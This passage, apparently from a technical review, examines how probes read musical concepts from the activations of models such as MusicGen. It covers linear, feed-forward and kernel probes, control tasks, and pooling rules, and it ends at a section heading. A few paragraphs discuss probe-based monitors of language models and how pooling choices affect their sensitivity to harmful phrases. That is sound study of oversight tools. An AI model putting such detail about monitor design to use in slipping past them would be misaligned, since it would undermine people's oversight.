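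An RFM can also find the subtraction rule itself. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) trained RFMs on arithmetic modulo 61, with the two numbers encoded separately, as in the interval example. The predictor fitted every training pair from the first round, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero for several rounds before rising sharply to 100 per cent. In the final M for subtraction, the entries linking the two numbers formed diagonal stripes, a pattern that depends only on the difference between the numbers. Feed-forward networks trained on the same kind of task learned similar patterns.

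If a single root–upper note pair is missing from the training set, a probe will find it hard to classify because similar pairs are misleading at first. The eleven pairs with the same root and the eleven with the same upper note all have different labels from the missing pair. SynTheory doesn't test probes on unseen pairs. Each of its 144 interval pairs appears in 276 clips, so a random split puts versions of every pair in the training set, and a probe can succeed by memorizing the answer for each pair. Holding out whole pairs would show whether the probe had learned how the two notes determine the interval.

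Finer labels can also make the problem solvable for a linear probe. Labelling the exact scale, such as D Dorian, would give 84 classes instead of seven. A linear probe could then give each scale one point for the correct root and one for the correct collection, so only the correct scale would score two. This probe would need 172,116 parameters, about a sixth as many as the feed-forward probe. Merging the 84 classes into seven before training makes the task impossible for a linear probe.

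The same structure appeared in a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes struggled to read whether a square held a black or a white piece, but non-linear probes succeeded. Linear probes later worked when the labels instead marked each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A piece's colour depends on both this label and whose turn it is, just as an interval depends on both of its notes.

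### Which musical concepts are linear

Chord quality, such as major or minor, could pose the same problem. The twelve major triads together contain each pitch class three times, and so do the twelve minor triads, so the average over pitch classes alone is the same for both. In *Exploring the Internal Mechanisms of Music LLMs*, Ma and Xia (2024) found that MusicGen does not easily form linearly separable representations of chord quality. Probing improved substantially when they added vectors for other musical concepts to the model's activations, even in just one attention head per layer. But these improved scores come from a modified model, so they are weaker evidence of what a linear probe can read from MusicGen in normal use.

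A companion study, *Do Music LLMs Learn Symbolic Concepts?* (Ma, Li and Xia, 2024), found that MusicGen and MERT, another music transformer, represented pitch and chord root, and did so more strongly in deeper layers. The models retained a chord's root better than its quality.

More recent results suggest that linear probes have some difficulty with chords and severe difficulty with scales. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, the linear probe scored 0.834 on chord type, where chance is 0.25, but only 0.158 on scales, where chance is 0.143. The example with separate added parts predicts this near-chance score on scales, although a badly fitted probe could also produce it. The score on chords means that the activations contain more than a sum of pitch classes. The extra information could come from pitch height, since all of SynTheory's chords lie near middle C.

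Aria's activations also seem to contain more than a sum of separate parts for root and key signature. If they contained only that sum, and all 24 keys were equally common, a linear probe would be at chance for mode, because each root and each key signature would occur equally often in major and minor. Silberschein and colleagues' linear probe reached 82.1 per cent. Aria may compute mode directly, but Bach's chorales also contain easier clues. Some keys are much more common than others, and pieces in minor keys often raise the seventh note of the scale, which changes the set of notes.

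Concepts that describe the overall sound appear easier to read linearly. The 2026 study *Probing-Based Test-Time Steering of Music Diffusion Transformers* examined Stable Audio Open, which generates audio by gradually removing noise from a whole clip rather than predicting one token after another. Linear probes on its activations recovered strong directions for instruments, vocals and genre. Adding one of these directions during generation raised the probe's score for that concept steadily as steering strength increased, and affected other concepts less. The effect was greatest in early layers. Evaluation with a separate audio-language model confirmed that steering could suppress a concept, but gave weaker evidence that it could add one. Strong steering could also degrade the audio.

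Joe, Harshith and colleagues (2025), in *Genre Controlled Music Generation via Activation Steering*, similarly trained linear probes in the small MusicGen on rock, classical, electronic and jazz clips, then steered the model with the probes' weights. In a listening test, 24 participants chose which of two clips blended a pair of genres better. Trained musicians preferred the steered clip to one made with a text prompt in 74 to 81 per cent of trials, depending on the genres, and other listeners did so in 60 to 73 per cent. So these linear directions affect the output as well as predict the label. But recognising a genre doesn't require subtracting one note from another, so success with genre is little evidence about scales.

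A non-linear probe can also be used for steering. *Pitch-class Steering for Diffusion-based Music Generation via Latent-space Probes* (2026) describes a small convolutional probe with about 125,000 parameters, trained on the compressed audio representation that Stable Audio Open uses. The gradient of the probe's output shows how to change the representation to favour chosen pitch classes, but it has to be computed while the audio is being generated.

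### Control tasks and selectivity

A hidden layer that stores the answer for every pair of notes could also store labels with no musical meaning. Hewitt and Liang designed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They used part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence.

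A probe can predict these tags only by recognising the word from its activation and memorising the word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Each word must keep the same tag throughout, because if every occurrence had its own random tag, no probe could beat guessing on new text, and the control would not measure memorisation.

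They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates the widespread use of transformers. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout of 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

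The large feed-forward probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and more than 21 points higher on the random ones. Its high accuracy is therefore little evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech. Even the linear probe memorises a good deal. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units restores much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy, while dropout does not help. The feed-forward probe on SynTheory has 512 hidden units and relies on dropout, so these results are some reason for caution about it.

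Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer has higher accuracy than its second, 97.2 to 96.6, but lower selectivity, 26.0 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes each word's identity easier to read, and that the probe uses this as a shortcut.

A complex probe can still be worth using when its selectivity is low. Hewitt and Liang found that feed-forward probes were the most accurate on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, even after being tuned for selectivity. Some information about sentence structure seems to be available only to non-linear probes.

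### The case for the best probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued against preferring simple probes. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's expected cross-entropy on new data is at least as large, so subtracting it from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the activation carries about the label. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so one should use the best probe available, however complex.

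In the interval example, the uncertainty before seeing the activation is log₂ 12, or about 3.58 bits. The best linear probe assigns equal probability to all 12 intervals, so its cross-entropy is also 3.58 bits and its lower bound on the information in the activation is zero. A feed-forward probe can bring the cross-entropy close to zero, showing that the activation contains nearly all 3.58 bits. The linear probe's bound of zero therefore doesn't show that the activations lack information about intervals.

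Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control tasks themselves. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that stores each word's tag, so choosing probes for selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising. But knowing a language involves a lot of memorising, including the meaning of every word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises another objection, after a probe that seemed selective by other tests reached 74.5 per cent on random tags. Control tasks are based on the assumption that success on random tags is due to the probe alone, but each tag depends on the word's identity, which the activation may make easy to read.

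The information-theoretic view, however, implies that probes can reveal little about a model. Pimentel and colleagues prove that if a model gives every sentence different activations, those activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of the language, regardless of the model. The researchers conclude that future work should define ease of extraction more precisely.

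Pimentel and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared BERT, an early transformer language model, with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about parts of speech, because they also reveal which word is present. But the estimates were higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish BERT's was 0.13 bits lower than fastText's. They attribute this to limited training data, so even their best probes were partly measuring how easily the information could be learned.

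Pimentel and colleagues ask how much information about a label the activations contain, and a stronger probe is always better for measuring that. A probe that can learn almost any labelling is poorly suited to Hewitt and Liang's question, which is how far a probe's accuracy reflects the way the model has organised that information. In the interval example, the feed-forward probe correctly shows that the activations contain the information, but the probe's hidden layer computed the interval, so the result is not evidence that the model did.

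A monitor can therefore use whichever probe works best on new inputs with an acceptable amount of compute. But a linear probe's success is stronger evidence than a large feed-forward probe's for claims about what the model itself computes.

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) showed that randomising the labels, as Hewitt and Liang do, and randomising the activations are equivalent ways to construct a control. Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This number includes the bits needed to describe or train the probe. A large probe that memorises random tags can be accurate but needs a long description, so the measure penalises it without a separate control task.

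Researchers still use control tasks, adapting the random labels to the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning would lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases. Their average lead in AUROC was 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B.

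On SynTheory's scales, a probe could take the corresponding shortcut by recognising the melody. A control task could give each of the 168 melodies a random scale label, kept the same across all 92 instruments. If the feed-forward probe learned these labels about as well as the real ones, its 0.905 accuracy on the real labels with MusicGen large would be weak evidence that the model organises melodies by scale. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues report such a control.

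## Choosing a fixed rule for combining tokens

Linear, feed-forward and kernel probes all take one vector as input, but a four-second clip has 200 activations at each layer of MusicGen. A fixed pooling rule combines them into one vector the same way for every clip, without learning which positions matter. A more complex probe can't recover information that the rule discards.

### The common rules

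Let h₁ to h_T be the activations at the T token positions, and let z be the vector that the probe receives. The last column of the table gives each rule's result for a single coordinate whose values at eight positions are 0, 0, 6, 2, 0, 0, 1 and 3.

| Rule | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Last-token readout | z = h_T | 3 |
| Mean pooling | z = (1/T) Σ hₜ over all positions | 1.5 |
| Max pooling | each coordinate of z is the largest value of that coordinate at any position | 6 |
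| Trailing window of w tokens | z = (1/w) Σ hₜ over the last w positions | 1 (w = 4) |
| Segment-wise pooling | z = (c₁, …, c_K), where c_k is the mean of segment k | 0, 4, 0, 2 (K = 4) |

Mean pooling gives every token the same weight, so it dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry. Max pooling preserves such a signal but, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) points out, is more sensitive to outliers. Max pooling takes the highest value of each coordinate separately, so the pooled vector can combine values from many tokens and resemble none of the original activations. It can also miss a concept that lowers a coordinate at a few positions.

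A trailing window still depends on the end of the sequence, but averages out some of the final token's peculiarities. Agarwal tests windows of 4, 8 and 16 tokens. In MusicGen, 16 positions cover about a third of a second, less than one beat at 120 beats per minute.

Segment-wise pooling keeps the segments in order, so a probe can distinguish early events from late ones, but it also makes the input larger. With MusicGen large, four segments give 8,192 coordinates instead of 2,048, so a linear probe for seven scales needs 57,351 parameters instead of 14,343. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) describes this method for the convolutional networks that preceded transformers. It cites Johnson and Zhang, who found 20 averaged regions useful for classifying documents by topic, since the opening sentences usually introduce the topic. For sentiment classification,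 a single max-pooling step over the whole text worked best.

Agarwal's "hierarchical" rule also computes the means of four segments, but then averages them into one vector, which discards their order. If the segments have equal lengths, the result is the plain mean. In the example, the segment means 0, 4, 0 and 2 average to 1.5. If the number of tokens isn't a multiple of four, the last segment is shorter and each of its tokens gets more weight. A text of 17 tokens splits into segments of 5, 5, 5 and 2, so each of the last two tokens has a weight of 1/8 instead of 1/17. But most of Agarwal's passages have 300 to 500 tokens, and the difference is much smaller at that length. With 301 tokens, each token in the last segment has a weight of 1/292 instead of 1/301. The two rules should therefore give almost the same vector for these passages.

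### Averaging activations or averaging scores

Instead of pooling the activations and scoring the result, one can score each token and pool the scores. For a linear probe and mean pooling, the two procedures are equivalent:

w · ((1/T) Σ hₜ) + b = (1/T) Σ (w · hₜ + b)

Averaging a linear probe's per-token scores gives the same result as applying the probe to the mean activation, because a weighted sum of an average equals the average of the weighted sums. Kramár and colleagues define their linear probe in the per-token form. This form is convenient for a monitor, which can keep a running total of scores without storing the activations. It also shows which positions raised the overall score, although a high score at one token may reflect something earlier in the text.

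The equivalence applies to raw scores, before a sigmoid or softmax converts them into probabilities. Suppose three tokens have scores of 6, −2 and −2. Their average is 0.67, which a sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.66, so the classification is positive at a threshold of 0.5. Converting each score first gives probabilities of 0.998, 0.119 and 0.119, which average 0.41, so the classification is negative.

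It also applies only to a given set of weights. Training a probe to classify each token separately can produce different weights from training it on the average. In per-token training, the tokens from the first three notes of an ascending C Lydian scale would be labeled "Lydian", even though C Ionian starts with the same three notes.

With max pooling, applying the probe before pooling can give a different score from applying it after, even if the probe is linear. For example, a probe with weights 1 and −1 scores the token activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) as 1 and −1, so the maximum score is 1. Taking the maximum of each coordinate first gives (1, 1), which the probe scores as 0.

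Kramár and colleagues also describe fixed rules from earlier monitoring research that combine per-token scores. One takes the highest average over any window of consecutive tokens. Another takes the highest value of a running score, which averages each new token's score with the previous running score. If one token in a 200-token prompt scores 8 and the rest score 0, the overall mean is 0.04, the highest average over ten tokens is 0.8, the running score peaks at 4, and the plain maximum is 8. Rules that are more sensitive to a single harmful phrase are also more sensitive to a single misread token.

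### Why the order matters for a feed-forward probe

A feed-forward probe applies ReLU, and the ReLU of an average generally differs from the average of the ReLUs. For inputs of 1 and −1, averaging first gives 0, while applying ReLU first gives 0.5.

The choice of rule affects what the probe can detect. In this constructed example, each clip has two positions, and each activation has two coordinates. The first coordinate is 1 while a piano plays, and the second is 1 while a flute plays.

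| Clip | First position | Second position | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both together, then silence | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Piano, then flute | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Piano throughout | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Flute throughout | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Suppose the probe has to detect whether the instruments ever play at the same time. The top two clips have the same mean, so no probe can separate them after mean pooling. A network applied to each token before averaging can separate them with one hidden unit, ReLU(piano + flute − 1). Its average output is 0.5 when the instruments play together and 0 when they take turns.

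Now suppose the probe has to detect whether both instruments occur anywhere in the clip. Averaging per-token outputs fails whatever the network, because the score for "piano, then flute" is halfway between the scores for "piano throughout" and "flute throughout" and so can't be higher than both. A feed-forward probe on the mean can succeed, but it needs two hidden units to compute the score −|piano − flute|, which is 0 for clips with both instruments and −1 for clips with one.

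Papers should therefore report whether they pool before or after the non-linear layer. Wei and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both average the activations first. The text of Kramár and colleagues' paper describes a feed-forward network applied to the pooled activation, but the formula averages the network's outputs over the tokens.

The order also affects how much computation the probe needs. A network with 2,048 inputs and 512 hidden units needs about a million multiplications each time it runs. Pooling first requires one run per clip, while scoring every token of a MusicGen clip requires 200.

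### When the mean beats the last token

Averaging weakens a signal that only some tokens carry, but it also reduces noise. A simple model illustrates how the two effects compare, though it isn't meant to describe any real transformer.

Suppose each token has a score along one direction, and the scores of k of the T tokens, including the last, rise by μ when the concept is present. Every score also contains noise, meaning any variation unrelated to the concept. The noise has standard deviation σ, and its correlation between any two positions is ρ.

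With last-token readout, the two classes differ by μ and the noise is σ, so the signal-to-noise ratio is μ/σ. With mean pooling, the difference shrinks to kμ/T. The variance of the average comes from T individual variances of σ² and T(T − 1) covariances of ρσ², all divided by T²:

variance of the mean = σ²(1 + (T − 1)ρ) / T

Dividing the signal by the square root of this variance gives the signal-to-noise ratio of the mean. It exceeds μ/σ when

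k > √(T(1 + (T − 1)ρ))

μ and σ cancel out, so the threshold depends only on the number of tokens, T, and the correlation, ρ. For T = 200 and ρ = 0, the threshold is √200, or about 14. For ρ = 0.1, it is √(200 × 20.9) = √4,180, or about 65. A modest correlation therefore raises the share of tokens that must carry the signal from 7 per cent to almost a third.

Suppose the noise is normally distributed, μ equals σ, and 50 of the 200 tokens carry the signal. Last-token readout then has an AUROC of 0.76. Mean pooling reaches 0.99 if the noise is uncorrelated between tokens, but only 0.71 if the correlation is 0.1.

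Correlation matters even more in long texts. With 10,000 tokens and uncorrelated noise, 100 signal tokens, or 1 per cent, are enough for the mean to do better. With a correlation of 0.1, about 3,160 are needed. The required share never falls below √0.1, or about 32 per cent, however long the text, because averaging more tokens can't remove the noise they have in common.

In SynTheory, the instrument is a plausible source of such shared noise because it stays the same throughout a clip and could shift every token's score in the same direction. A trained probe can avoid some of this noise by choosing a direction that the instrument hardly affects. The relevant correlation is therefore the one along the probe's direction, which may be much lower than the correlation between whole activations.

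The model favors last-token readout because it assumes that the final token carries the full signal. If that token carried only half the signal, the thresholds would roughly halve, to 7 and 32 tokens.

Averaging a trailing window of tokens can beat both rules if the signal is concentrated at the end. If the last 20 of 200 tokens carry the signal and ρ is 0.1, averaging the last 16 gives 2.5 times the signal-to-noise ratio of the last token alone, while averaging all 200 gives 0.3 times. But if the 20 tokens are spread evenly through the clip, the window contains about two of them, and its ratio falls to about 0.3 times that of the last token.

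Taking the maximum works well when a strong signal appears at a single, unpredictable position. If one of 200 tokens scores 5σ higher and the noise is independent, the mean score gives an AUROC of 0.60, while the maximum gives one above 0.95. However, the maximum tends to rise with length even when there is no signal. The largest of 200 independent noise values averages about 2.7σ, and the largest of 10,000 about 3.9σ. A monitor with a fixed threshold would therefore raise more false alarms on longer texts.

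### Does averaging destroy order?

One objection to mean pooling is that it ignores order. Shuffling a clip's 200 activations leaves their average unchanged, but reordering the chords changes the progression. SynTheory's 19 chord progressions show how much this matters in practice.

Musicians number chords by the scale note they start on, usually with capitals for major chords and lower case for minor ones. Six of the progressions use the same four chords, I, IV, V and vi, in different orders: I–IV–vi–V, I–V–vi–IV, I–vi–IV–V, IV–I–V–vi, V–vi–IV–I and vi–IV–I–V. The paper prints the last chord of IV–I–V–vi as "Vi", but Wei and colleagues' project page has "vi". Two of the minor progressions, i–VI–III–VII and i–VI–VII–III, also differ only in chord order.

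Suppose each activation identified only the current chord, numbered relative to the key. If all the chords last equally long, the average would show only how often each one occurs. The six major progressions would have the same average, as would the two minor ones, so a probe could get only one progression in each group right. The other 11 have distinct mixtures of chords. Since every progression has the same number of clips, the highest possible accuracy would be 13/19, or about 0.68.

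This ceiling assumes that the activations encode the key. If they encoded only the actual chords, the two minor progressions would look the same as the six major ones, and the ceiling would be 12/19, or 0.63. For example, i–VI–III–VII in A minor is A minor, F, C and G, which are also vi, IV, I and V in C major.

Mean-pooled probes score far above both ceilings. Wei and colleagues' probes reach at least 0.870 on every transformer they tested, and Zhao and colleagues' probe reaches 0.943 on MusicGen large. The averaged activations must therefore contain information about the order of the chords. Most of this information seems to become readable inside the transformer, since a probe on EnCodec's average output scores only 0.330.

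This is because each activation depends on its context. Rearranging the chords in the audio and running the model again changes the average activation, even though shuffling the activations after the model has computed them does not.

Even a simple form of attention can have this effect. Suppose four chords occupy one position each, and an attention head at each position averages all the chords so far. The first output contains only the first chord, the second is half the first chord and half the second, and so on. Averaging the four outputs gives the chords weights of 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06, in order of appearance. In I–V–vi–IV, the V chord has a weight of 0.27, but in I–vi–IV–V it has a weight of 0.06. The average therefore depends on the order of the chords, although the pooling rule does not use it.

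The activations could also represent each chord together with the one before it. The average would then count transitions such as V to vi, and each of the six progressions has a different set of transitions. Four of the progressions are the same loop started at different points, so each lacks a different one of the loop's four transitions.

Mean pooling preserves the order of the chords only if each activation represents the chord and its time or context jointly. If each activation were instead the sum of one vector for the chord and another for the time, the average would be the average chord vector plus a constant, and the order would be lost.

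A high score on progressions does not require detailed information about order. If the average also revealed the first and last chords, only I–IV–vi–V and I–vi–IV–V would remain indistinguishable, and the ceiling would rise to 18/19, or 0.95. This may be how chroma features reach 0.869, because their average change over time depends only on the difference between the start and end of the clip.

### A mathematical analysis of pooling

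In *Pool Me Wisely*, Ennadir, Zólyomi and colleagues (2025) derived limits on how much a transformer's pooled output can change when its input changes slightly. They call a model (ε, σ, γ)-expressive if, for pairs of inputs at most ε apart, the probability that their pooled outputs differ by more than a chosen threshold σ is at most γ.

For each rule, they derive a value of γ of the form

γ = (pooling factor) × (ε/σ) × (d/(d − 1))² × C₁C₂

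Here d is the number of coordinates in each activation. C₁ depends on the attention weights and the number of tokens n, and C₂ depends on the feed-forward weights. The rules differ only in the pooling factor, which is 1/√n for the mean, 1 for the last token, √n for the sum and √min(n, d) for the max.

The proof bounds how much one transformer layer can amplify a change in its input, then multiplies that bound by the most the pooling rule can amplify a change. Markov's inequality turns the resulting bound on distance into a bound on probability. For the mean, the worst case is when all n activations move by the same amount δ in the same direction. The full table of activations then moves by √n × δ and the mean moves by δ, so the pooling factor is 1/√n.

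The theorem covers a single layer with bounded inputs, a modified form of layer normalisation and activation functions that don't amplify differences. For deeper models, Ennadir and colleagues multiply the bounds for the individual layers. Their proof bounds the influence of each input position on each output position, then uses the largest of these bounds for the whole layer. This step has a gap, because many small influences can add up to more than the largest bound. Fixing it would change C₁ but not the pooling factors.

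These results are less informative about probing than the word "expressive" suggests, because the definition requires similar inputs to have similar outputs without requiring different inputs to have different outputs. A model that gave every input the same output would satisfy the definition perfectly, with γ = 0, but a probe couldn't use its outputs to tell inputs apart.

The limits are also very loose. With 200 tokens, 2,048 coordinates, 32 attention heads, and the input bound and all weight matrix norms set to 1, γ is about 1,150 × ε/σ for last-token readout and 81 × ε/σ for mean pooling. A probability can't exceed 1, so the limit for mean pooling is informative only if ε is less than about σ/80.

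A probe can also rescale its input. When every clip has n tokens, the sum is n times the mean, so both contain the same information. Any difference in accuracy must come from training, for example because larger inputs produce larger gradients. Ennadir and colleagues suggest this as the reason the sum sometimes gives better results than the mean on time series.

They tested the rules on frozen models for images, text and time series, training only a small output layer and, for learned rules, the pooling weights. When they added random noise to the inputs, the sum was highly sensitive and the mean stayed stable, as the theory predicts. The accuracies fit the theory less well. The results below are for the language model Llama 3 8B, with all scores in percent.

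| Rule | Pooling factor | Banking queries | Tweet sentiment | Next token (top 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/√n | 87.6 | 67.3 | 56.0 |
| Last token | 1 | 45.1 | 60.4 | 90.6 |
| Sum | √n | 83.0 | 64.2 | 42.7 |
| Max | √min(n, d) | 75.3 | 64.8 | 32.2 |

Last-token readout is the worst of the four rules on both classification tasks and by far the best at predicting the next token. The pooling factor doesn't explain these results, since it would usually place last-token readout between the mean and the sum. A simpler explanation for the next-token result is that the model was trained to predict the next token from the activation at the last position. On tweet sentiment, the mean beat last-token readout in all six language models that Ennadir and colleagues tested, although they suggest that last-token readout should suit sentiment analysis.

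Their broader advice to choose the rule according to the task has better support. On time series, the smallest model they tested forecast traffic with a mean squared error of 0.273 from the last token and 1.724 from the mean. On the classification task FordA, the same model scored 76.4 per cent from the last token and 88.1 per cent from the mean. In one vision transformer, a special classification token scored higher than the mean at identifying bird species (77.5 against 71.5 per cent) but lower at recognising scenes (54.5 against 56.9 per cent).

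## Four readouts of MusicGen compared

Beaglehole and colleagues had steered language models using RFM probes trained on the last token's activation. Zhao and colleagues adapted the method to music and switched to mean pooling. To justify the change, they also trained RFMs on the last token, using the same frozen MusicGen large and SynTheory dataset. They reported both sets of scores alongside scores from a linear probe and the feed-forward scores that Wei and colleagues had published.

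| Concept | Chance | RFM, mean pooling | RFM, last token | Linear probe | Feed-forward probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 0.083 | 0.850 | 0.734 | 0.761 | 0.866 |
| Intervals | 0.083 | 0.975 | 0.743 | 0.618 | 0.972 |
| Scales | 0.143 | 0.956 | 0.546 | 0.158 | 0.905 |
| Chords | 0.25 | 0.984 | 0.866 | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Chord progressions | 0.053 | 0.943 | 0.811 | 0.725 | 0.901 |
| Time signatures | 0.125 | 0.900 | 0.771 | 0.729 | 0.905 |
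| Tempo (R²) | 0 | 0.985 | 0.959 | 0.972 | 0.965 |
| Average | | 0.942 | 0.776 | 0.685 | 0.929 |

All four columns of scores use the same MusicGen model, but the score for scales ranges from 0.158 to 0.956. Some of that range comes from pooling, and some from the type of probe and its tuning.

### What reading only the last token costs

For each concept, the table below shows how far the last-token RFM's score falls below the mean-pooled RFM's, both as a difference and as a share of the mean-pooled score's lead over chance. The last column is the last-token error divided by the mean-pooled error, where error is the share of wrong answers or, for tempo, one minus R².

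| Concept | Gap | Share of the lead over chance lost | Error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scales | 0.410 | 50% | 10.3 |
| Intervals | 0.232 | 26% | 10.3 |
| Chord progressions | 0.132 | 15% | 3.3 |
| Time signatures | 0.129 | 17% | 2.3 |
| Chords | 0.118 | 16% | 8.4 |
| Notes | 0.116 | 15% | 1.8 |
| Tempo | 0.026 | 3% | 2.7 |

The average gap is 0.166, but scales account for over a third of the total. Without them, the average falls to about 0.126. The gaps for progressions, time signatures, chords and notes are all roughly the same size.

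The readout also changes which concepts MusicGen seems to represent well. Scales have the third-highest of the six accuracies with mean pooling, but the lowest with last-token readout, well behind single notes.

It can even reverse a conclusion about what the transformer does. Wei and colleagues' probe on the averaged output of EnCodec, MusicGen's audio compressor, scored 0.965 on intervals. The last-token RFM scores 0.743, so someone with only these two figures might conclude that the transformer makes intervals much harder to read. The mean-pooled RFM scores 0.975, which suggests that it does no such thing. (The EnCodec probe was a different type, so this is a rough comparison.)

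### The explanation given to reviewers

Zhao and colleagues presented the paper at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. During the public peer review beforehand, one of the three reviewers asked what the difference between the two RFM rows implied. Zhao and colleagues replied on 20 November 2025 that last-token readout assumes the model can compress all the relevant information into the final position, which may not be true of musical attributes that unfold over time. They wrote that mean pooling is especially important for tempo, time signature, scales and chord progressions, but reported no new measurements in the reply.

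This explanation fits scales, but tempo has the smallest gap of the seven concepts. Progressions and time signatures lose only slightly more than notes and chords, even though SynTheory's note and chord clips repeat the same sound on every beat. Intervals, which are not on the list, have the second-largest gap. The average gap is 0.174 for the four named concepts and 0.155 for the other three, but without scales the average for the named concepts drops to 0.096.

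Tempo's gap is a difference in R², which isn't on the same scale as a difference in accuracy. Its squared error nearly triples with last-token readout, so the typical error grows by about 65 per cent. That is a rise from roughly 8 to 14 beats per minute if the test clips contain only very slow and very fast tempos, as Wei and colleagues' did, or from 6 to 9 if they cover the whole range evenly. Zhao and colleagues report a 70/15/15 split but don't specify which tempo distribution they used. Tempo is harder to read from the last token, but even when ranked by growth in error, it comes only fifth of the seven.

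In another reply to the same reviewer, Zhao and colleagues wrote that the tempo probe essentially learns event density, meaning how often sounds begin. This suggests a possible reason for the result. The rate is constant within each SynTheory tempo clip, so the final position may not need to summarise any changes.

The interval clips would allow a more direct test. The two notes sound together in a third of the clips and alternate in the rest. If the problem is that the information arrives at different times, the last-token probe should do much worse on the alternating clips. The published score combines both kinds of clip.

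### Averaging and sequential concepts

Mean pooling has its own drawback. In their discussion of limitations, Zhao and colleagues write that averaged activations "discard temporal ordering", and that their probes therefore do worse on scales, chord progressions and time signatures than on more local concepts such as notes or chords.

Their classification scores mostly don't fit this description. The mean-pooled RFM reaches 0.956 on scales, 0.943 on progressions and 0.900 on time signatures, all higher than its 0.850 on notes. Only chords, at 0.984, fit it. Correcting for chance doesn't change the order.

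Elsewhere in the paper, Zhao and colleagues justify mean pooling by saying that it "better captures temporal structure" than the last token. The two statements are compatible, because each activation in the average already contains some information about its context. That information seems to be enough for most of SynTheory's sequential clips.

A pooling rule that kept the order could still raise accuracy, but by at most 0.044 on scales, 0.057 on progressions and 0.100 on time signatures, because accuracy can't exceed 1. Averaging may not be the cause of even these shortfalls. Wei and colleagues averaged Jukebox's activations over time too, and their probes scored 0.978, 0.971 and 1.000 on the same three concepts. MusicGen may store order differently, so testing this would require training an order-preserving probe on it. Zhao and colleagues suggest several kinds for future work.

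### Which comparisons are clean

Three kinds of probe and two pooling rules make six combinations. The published scores cover the RFM with both rules, the feed-forward probe with mean pooling, and the linear probe with one rule, which the paper does not specify.

Only the two RFM rows isolate the effect of pooling, and only if both probes were tuned equally well. For mean-pooled activations, the appendix describes a search over 100 random settings for each layer's probe and another 300 for a model that combines the layers. It doesn't specify whether the last-token probes received the same search. This matters because a kernel machine's accuracy depends on its bandwidth, the distance over which two activations count as similar. Averages over 200 positions usually lie closer together than single activations do, so a range of bandwidths that suits one may not suit the other. Poor tuning could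 plausibly explain a few points of the gap, but probably not the 0.410 gap on scales.

The method for combining layers comes from Beaglehole and colleagues. Each layer's probe supplies a few directions that strongly affect the probe's output. The method projects that layer's activation onto these directions, joins the results from all layers into one list, and trains a second predictor on the list. For scales and progressions, Zhao and colleagues chose between 8 and 24 directions per layer. If all 48 layers contribute that many, the second predictor receives between 384 and 1,152 numbers.

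The feed-forward probe was tuned less than the RFM. Wei and colleagues used the same settings throughout, chosen by a search at a single layer, and then picked the best layer for each concept. That makes 48 candidate probes per concept, compared with 4,800 for the RFM before it combines any layers. Both used mean pooling, so the difference between their scores reflects the type of probe, the tuning and possibly the number of layers.

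The RFM's average is only 0.013 higher, though one reviewer listed the higher average among the paper's strengths. The RFM scores higher by 0.051 on scales, 0.042 on progressions, 0.020 on tempo and 0.003 on intervals, and slightly lower on the other three. Combining layers can easily have a larger effect than the difference in averages. In Beaglehole and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a combined RFM scored 1.7 to 4.5 percentage points higher than the best single-layer RFM on three hallucination tasks and 5.7 points lower on a fourth.

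The size of the music model matters at least as much. Wei and colleagues' feed-forward probe averaged 0.950 on the small MusicGen, higher than the RFM's 0.942 on the large one. The RFM's lead on progressions is somewhat more impressive than its average, because Zhao and colleagues only had enough memory to train on part of that dataset. Still, the table is weak evidence that kernel probes are better than small feed-forward ones. A fair test would run the same search over settings and layers for both.

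### What the linear probe read

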